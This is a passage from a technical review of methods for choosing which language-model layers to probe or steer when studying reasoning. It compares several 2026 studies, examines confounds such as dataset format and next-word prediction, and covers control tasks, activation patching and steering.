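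An all-layer probe also can't show where the information is. Each hidden state contains much of what was in the state before it, so training could shift weight from layer 15 to layer 16 with little effect on the predictions. A large weight on one layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer is more informative than its neighbors.

A weighted average of the layers has far fewer parameters to fit, but it seems to work badly. In Batra and colleagues' tests on encoders, an average with weights learned from labels scored 0.83 points below the last layer alone. A model's layers do not all encode information in the same way, so averaging their states can blur what each contains.

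Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, combined layers more flexibly. They averaged each layer's states over the tokens and linked each layer to four others in a fixed pattern. A small trained network passed information along the links and merged the results into one vector. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B, with an average over five classification tasks and a rank correlation (times 100) for one test of sentence similarity:

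| Method | Classification accuracy | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 60.3 | 45.6 |
| Best single layer | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Weighted sum of layers | 57.6 | 45.8 |
| Small network on the last layer only | 84.0 | 48.9 |
| Small network on all layers | 88.2 | 63.1 |

On classification, the network using all layers gained 28 points over the plain last layer, but a small network using only the last layer gained 24, so most of the improvement came from the more flexible classifier. The extra layers helped more with sentence similarity, where a network on the last layer alone gained 3 points. None of the tasks involves reasoning.

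The trained network did not help identify the best layer either. Accuracy hardly changed when Ulanovski and colleagues randomly reassigned the layers' positions in the pattern, and all layers contributed about equally in an analysis of what the network relied on.

### Reading the path across the layers

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) reject the search for one best layer. They call the usual choice of layer unprincipled and cite steering experiments in which only a narrow band of middle layers worked and results varied between datasets. They also suspect that a probe on one layer often learns which words are present rather than whether the reasoning is valid.

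Their method reads how each token's state changes from layer to layer:

$$d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell}$$

where $t$ is the token's position. Anything that stays the same between two layers cancels out. If a state goes from (5, 1.0) to (5, 1.4), the change is (0, 0.4), and the constant 5, which might only encode which word it is, disappears. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, then goes through all the changes and judges whether the answer is correct. For a text of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model, the sequence has about 1,600 vectors.

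Damirchi and colleagues first tried simpler summaries of the path, such as the length of each change and how sharply the path turns. The length of the changes worked best, but no summary predicted correctness consistently across datasets and models, so they used a trained network instead.

Taking differences removes the constant part of a state, which can also contain information about the reasoning. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* tested how much this matters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a linear probe on one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the path method. The researchers then built a detector that combines the path with two limited views of the states at six layers. One view keeps the direction of each state but not its length. The other replaces each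 state with the nearest of 128 learned reference points, which gives only its rough location.

They trained each method on one question set and averaged its accuracy over eight, then averaged again over three choices of training set:

| Model | One-layer probe | Path only | Path and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.8% | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 74.1% | 71.6% | 82.2% |

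The path alone beat a well-chosen single layer in only one of the three models. Combining the two was 8 to 14 points better than using the stronger one alone, a large gain for anyone who mainly wants to detect errors.

The combination still requires a choice of layers. With the six states taken from the early third of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 63.7%, barely above the 63.1% for the path alone with the same training set. The detector also has about 5 million trained parameters, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe on one layer. Like any flexible probe, it may compute part of the answer itself. That is fine for a monitor, but it makes the detector a poor tool for studying the language model's own reasoning.

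### A procedure with labels and one without

A researcher with labels could proceed as follows:

1. Decide on the token position, the score and the rule for ties before looking at any results.
2. Set aside a test set, keeping all the steps from one question together. Sweep the layers on the rest of the data, including the last few.
3. Find the band of layers whose scores are too close to the best to tell apart, and take the layer in the middle of the band. For steering, run a separate sweep that measures the effect of steering.
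4. Score the chosen layer once on the test set, and publish the scores of all the layers from the sweep. With only a few hundred examples, use nested cross-validation instead of a single test set.

A researcher without labels has to rely more on earlier work:

1. Look for published sweeps of a similar property, in a similar model, at the same kind of token. For properties of reasoning, a relative depth of about 0.6 is a reasonable starting point.
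2. Before running the analysis, also fix a lower and a higher depth, such as 0.45 and 0.8, and report the results at all three.
3. If the results disagree, label about 100 examples and test the three layers on them. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is enough to rule out a bad layer but not to rank two good ones.

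## How can one tell that the chosen layer shows reasoning and not something that goes with it?

A high score shows that a probe can predict its labels from the hidden states, but not how it does so. If every step labelled "checking" contains the word "check", a probe that detects the word will score as well as one that detects the checking. Sweeping the layers doesn't help, because the sweep will find the layer where the word is easiest to detect. Nested cross-validation corrects for luck in the choice of layer, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects the word or the checking.

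### A perfect score from three datasets

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some facts. They took 250 questions for each kind of reasoning, using a different dataset for each: LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems, for deduction; the science questions of ARC-Challenge for induction; and αNLI, which asks for the hypothesis that best explains two observations, for abduction.

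A linear probe predicted the kind of reasoning from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. The last token is the same in all 750 prompts, which partly explains the low early accuracy, so the rise is weaker evidence than it appears that reasoning features form with depth.

Sahoo and colleagues suspected that the probe was recognising the datasets. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from the hidden state and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

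### What the subtraction removes

That conclusion is too strong, because the subtraction would have produced the same result if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning differently. Suppose that one number in the hidden state averages 3 for deduction, 1 for induction and 2 for abduction. Each kind has its own dataset, so a regression whose inputs identify the dataset predicts these averages. Subtracting the predictions makes all three averages 0, whether the original differences came from punctuation or from reasoning.

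A linear probe then has nothing to work with. Let $\bar r_k$ be the average remainder for kind $k$, $\bar r$ the overall average and $n_k$ the number of questions. If a logistic probe starts with all its weights at zero, training can improve the weights for kind $k$ only by moving them along

$$n_k(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

Ordinary regression on the dataset makes this zero for every kind. Training a logistic probe has no false summits, so zero weights are then the best solution and the probe can only guess. (Ridge regression leaves a small trace of the differences, and splitting the data adds some noise.)

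Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove real signal and suggest removing only option count and response length in future work. That would still leave differences in topic and wording. The probe remained almost perfect when they compared only the two datasets with four options.

One of their supporting figures also looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options scores 33.3%. But αNLI is the only dataset with two options, so this classifier could identify all 250 abduction questions and guess half of the other 500 correctly, for a score of 67%.

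They also compared the model's written answers with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and 42.5% of the answers best matched the description of the intended kind. They read this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But with several hundred answers, chance would rarely give more than 37%, so the answers differ a little between datasets, either in how the model reasons or in what it is writing about.

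The study therefore shows that an experiment with one dataset per kind of reasoning can't separate reasoning from format. Format is the more likely explanation for most of that 100%, since logic passages and school science questions are easy to tell apart. But it is still an open question whether Qwen3-14B has features for kinds of reasoning.

Comparisons between models can have the same flaw. Harrasse and colleagues had each base model and each reasoning model write its own chains of thought, so differences between their hidden states could come from the text as well as the models. Running both models on the same chains would remove the difference in text.

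### Could the words alone predict it?

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the words instead of the hidden states. If it matches the probe's accuracy, the probe may be detecting only vocabulary.

In Mendi and Bent's study of when a model speaks up in a conversation, the probe barely beat the baseline text classifier before the chain of thought but far outscored it afterwards. The second comparison is less fair because the classifier read only the conversation, while the probe read a hidden state that also reflected the model's written reasoning, which may state the decision outright. A fair baseline would read that reasoning too.

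Mendi and Bent also probed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. At those points the probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68, about what it had been before the reasoning began. It jumped only at the very end, when the model was about to write its decision.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a text classifier on the same text. Both had to predict from the first step of a solution by Qwen2.5-3B whether the final answer would be wrong. The probe's AUROC was 0.79 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.84) and the text classifier's was 0.59. This is better evidence that the model has computed something relevant, although the interval is wide.

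Yuan and colleagues describe the error signal as invisible in the text. But their text classifier weighs which words occur and can't do arithmetic, so a stronger reader might find the error. Because the hidden state is computed from the text, a sufficiently capable reader could work out anything it contains about the error.

A second useful baseline is a probe on the model's state just before the reasoning begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), such probes predicted Gemma 2 9B's final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.956 on three of four tasks, and 0.878 on the fourth, logical deduction. If a probe halfway through a chain predicts the answer on one of the first three tasks, it may be detecting information that was already present before the reasoning began.

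### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A researcher can also shuffle the labels among the examples and retrain the probe. The new score shows what the procedure achieves when the labels mean nothing, and it may be higher than the score expected from guessing. Mendi and Bent trained a probe to recognise which of five kinds of situation a conversation contained, where guessing would score 20%. With shuffled labels, the probe scored about 29%. With the real labels, it scored 51% before the reasoning and 34% at the end, which is only about five points above the shuffled-label score.

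Shuffling the labels exposes leaks between training and test data, and probes flexible enough to fit anything. It doesn't expose a confound such as format, because it breaks the label's link to format as well as to reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed this test easily (p < 0.0002 with 5,000 shuffles). Harrasse and colleagues' state-swap test has a similar limit, since it shows that regimes differ but not what the difference is.

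Control tasks test for memorisation more directly. As *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) explains, Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019 because an expressive probe may learn the task itself. In their version, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control reveals little about the model, but scores of 95% and 60% would be much better evidence.

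For chains of thought, a researcher could give each problem a random label, train the probe on some steps from each chain and test it on the others. A high score would mean that the probe can recognise individual problems, which could inflate scores in any study that lets steps from one chain appear in both training and test data.

### Comparing answers to the same problem

The best protection against a format confound is to compare examples with the same format. Yuan and colleagues had each model attempt 50 problems five times and looked at the problems that had both right and wrong attempts. The wording and difficulty of the question can't explain a difference in the probe's score between attempts at the same problem.

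For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.56 and 0.36. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-14B (0.50 and 0.45). In the one reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, wrong attempts scored slightly lower than right ones, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The probe's AUROC across different problems was 0.85 in that model. So for reasoning models, it's unclear how much the score reflects mistakes and how much it reflects the difficulty of the problem.

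Zhong and colleagues' proof-graph probes had a similar advantage because they compared statements from the same puzzle. Sahoo and colleagues also recommend looking for subtypes of reasoning within one dataset.

### Is the probe reading the next word?

Just before a model writes a word, its hidden state has to favour that word. A probe may therefore appear to detect a decision when it detects only what the model is about to write.

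Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates before choosing one. They probed Qwen3.5-4B at the token before its first mention of a wrong candidate, in chains where it had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear, and a second probe of the same design predicted the final answer. At the last layer, the first probe was right 97% of the time (23% by guessing) and the second 22% (19% by guessing).

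Moving to a middle layer doesn't solve the problem. At layer 20 of 32, the two probes scored 91% and 21%. That relative depth, 0.63, is within the range Harrasse and colleagues chose partly to avoid states dominated by the output. At layer 16, neither probe worked.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the second probe was too weak. They added a tenth of the correct candidate's vector to each state and retrained the probe, and its accuracy rose to 32%. The probe could therefore have detected a faint signal of that form, though the model may encode its answer in some other way.

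In the same puzzles, the final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Probe accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the model stated the answer in its conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A researcher who probed only the last of these positions might have concluded that the model had already determined the answer.

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in another experiment. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions in its thinking mode, and the probes could use the whole chain of thought so far. The baseline was to always guess each target's most common letter. At layer 22, the probes beat it by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23 points when predicting the next letter the model would mention. They predicted the final answer well above baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. The two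 experiments differ in model, task, probe and position, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

It takes little extra work to train a second probe, at the same layer and position, to predict what the model is about to write. At the ends of sentences, this probe would predict whether the next word is "So", "Wait" or something else. One could then test whether the reasoning probe still works among states for which the second probe predicts the same word.

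### Changing the state to see what happens

None of these checks shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

One way is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another, as Scott and colleagues did with ambiguous words. Suppose a model is solving a problem about three boxes of 15 eggs, and we copy in a state from a problem about three boxes of 12. If the answer changes from 45 to 36, the copied state carried information that the model uses. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual form, which copies a state from a correct run into one that fails.

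Patching a whole state replaces everything in it, including the preparation for the next word. When Han and colleagues swapped states at layer 20 between mentions of two candidates, the next mention changed to match the new state in 70% of cases, compared with 9% for a state from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. Patching in the first layers is also easy to misread because it is almost the same as replacing the words. For that reason, *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports large effects there when a model judges whether a solution is valid. But it also found fairly large effects at the layers where probes were most accurate, so patching and probing can agree.

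Steering is more selective, since it changes the state only along one direction. But any push can change what a model writes, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. If $k$ of $N$ random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B at layer 32, from one kind of reasoning towards another, on at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong. The model then got 40% of them right, but steering in 20 random directions gave an average of 31.7%, and five of those directions did at least as well as the chosen one (p = 6/21 = 0.286).

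Given this control, the gain can't be credited to the reasoning direction, but the result doesn't rule out an effect. With 15 questions, the standard error of the 40% is about 13 percentage points, and with 20 random directions the p-value could not have been lower than 0.048.

Random directions are also a fairly weak control. Hidden states vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and a random direction lies mostly outside that set, so shifting the states along it may have little effect on the model. A stricter control would be a direction computed from the same states with shuffled labels.

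### When steering fails

Most attempts to steer reasoning with a probe's direction have had little success. Yuan and colleagues removed the error direction while two models were solving problems, and accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Jia and Mu generated 11,556 continuations while steering along a single direction, and couldn't reliably change how the model reacted to a mistake at any layer or strength they tried. Using eight directions together changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had carried the mistake through.

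In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough search in a model with only 3 million parameters, which they had trained on number puzzles with explicit backtracking. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But none of the directions the researchers found consistently improved the solutions, even when they optimised one specifically to make correct answers more likely.

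Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their steering results are consistent with this, but they measured only whether accuracy improved. A signal that a step is wrong doesn't contain the correct step, so the model might use the signal to express doubt or check its work without becoming more accurate. A test of causal use should measure those behaviours too.

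Their patching experiment is weaker evidence. Blending states from a correct attempt into the 3-billion-parameter model at half strength reduced its accuracy from 65% to zero, but states from a different text could disrupt the computation whether or not the model uses its error signal.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to change

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared probing and steering layer by layer in three models that process text, sound and images, but for emotion rather than reasoning. It tested whether probes trained on speech or images could recognise emotions in text, and whether steering could make the model's writing more joyful, angry or sad. For one model, the steering sweep covered all 28 layers and used 16,800 generated texts.

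| Model | Layers, numbered from 0 | Best for probing | Best for steering | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The peaks are 7 to 10 layers apart, but all three correlations are positive, so a layer that is good for one purpose is somewhat more likely to be good for the other.

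Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle of the Qwen model was 26 times as effective as steering at layer 27, the best layer for probing, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. With one layer each, the joy score rose by 0.15 at layer 18 and by 0.02 at layer 27, about a sevenfold difference. Some of that gap comes from the architecture, because layer 27 is the last layer and no later attention can use the changed state.

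They suggest that steering works where the information is already readable and enough layers remain to act on it:

$$\text{steering effect} \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe score} - \theta) \times \max(0,\ \text{layers left} - \tau)$$

The idea is sensible, but the evidence for the formula is weak. The values of $\theta$ and $\tau$ were chosen separately for each model to predict a single number, the best steering layer. Even so, the prediction for MiniCPM was nine layers off.

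*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes another mismatch between what a probe can read and what affects the output, in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, changing the states at an object's position altered the count, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the last layers, the probe read it accurately, but changing those states had no effect, apparently because attention had already passed the information to the position that produces the answer. Information can therefore stay readable at a position after the model has stopped using it there.

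The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction, with steering having more effect in early layers. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, studied how models represent the size of numbers. In early layers, where the arrangement of numbers by size was weakest, steering along the size direction affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as steering along random directions, but the ratio was only 1.2 in later layers, where the arrangement was clearest. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of one model, so its accuracy could not have identified layer 5, where steering had its largest effect.

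Separation between the classes can still help predict where steering will work. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steered three language models towards five behaviours, such as sycophancy, in multiple-choice questions. They projected the training examples onto each layer's steering direction and divided the distance between the two class averages by the typical spread within a class. Steering at the layer with the highest ratio achieved a median of 83% of the best possible gain. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best one raised this to 97%.

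This conflicts with Wang and colleagues less than it seems to. Hundia and colleagues measured separation along the same direction they used for steering, while a trained probe can use any direction. They also measured how much of the gain their chosen layer kept, not how many layers it was from the best one. A layer some distance from the best one can still work well if the gain falls off slowly around the peak. Their sweep left out layers 0 to 9, and none of the behaviours they studied was a step of reasoning.

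In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering ranged from −0.29 to 0.64, depending on the model and the property. A probe sweep can suggest which layers to try first, but showing that the model uses a feature at a particular layer requires an intervention at that layer.
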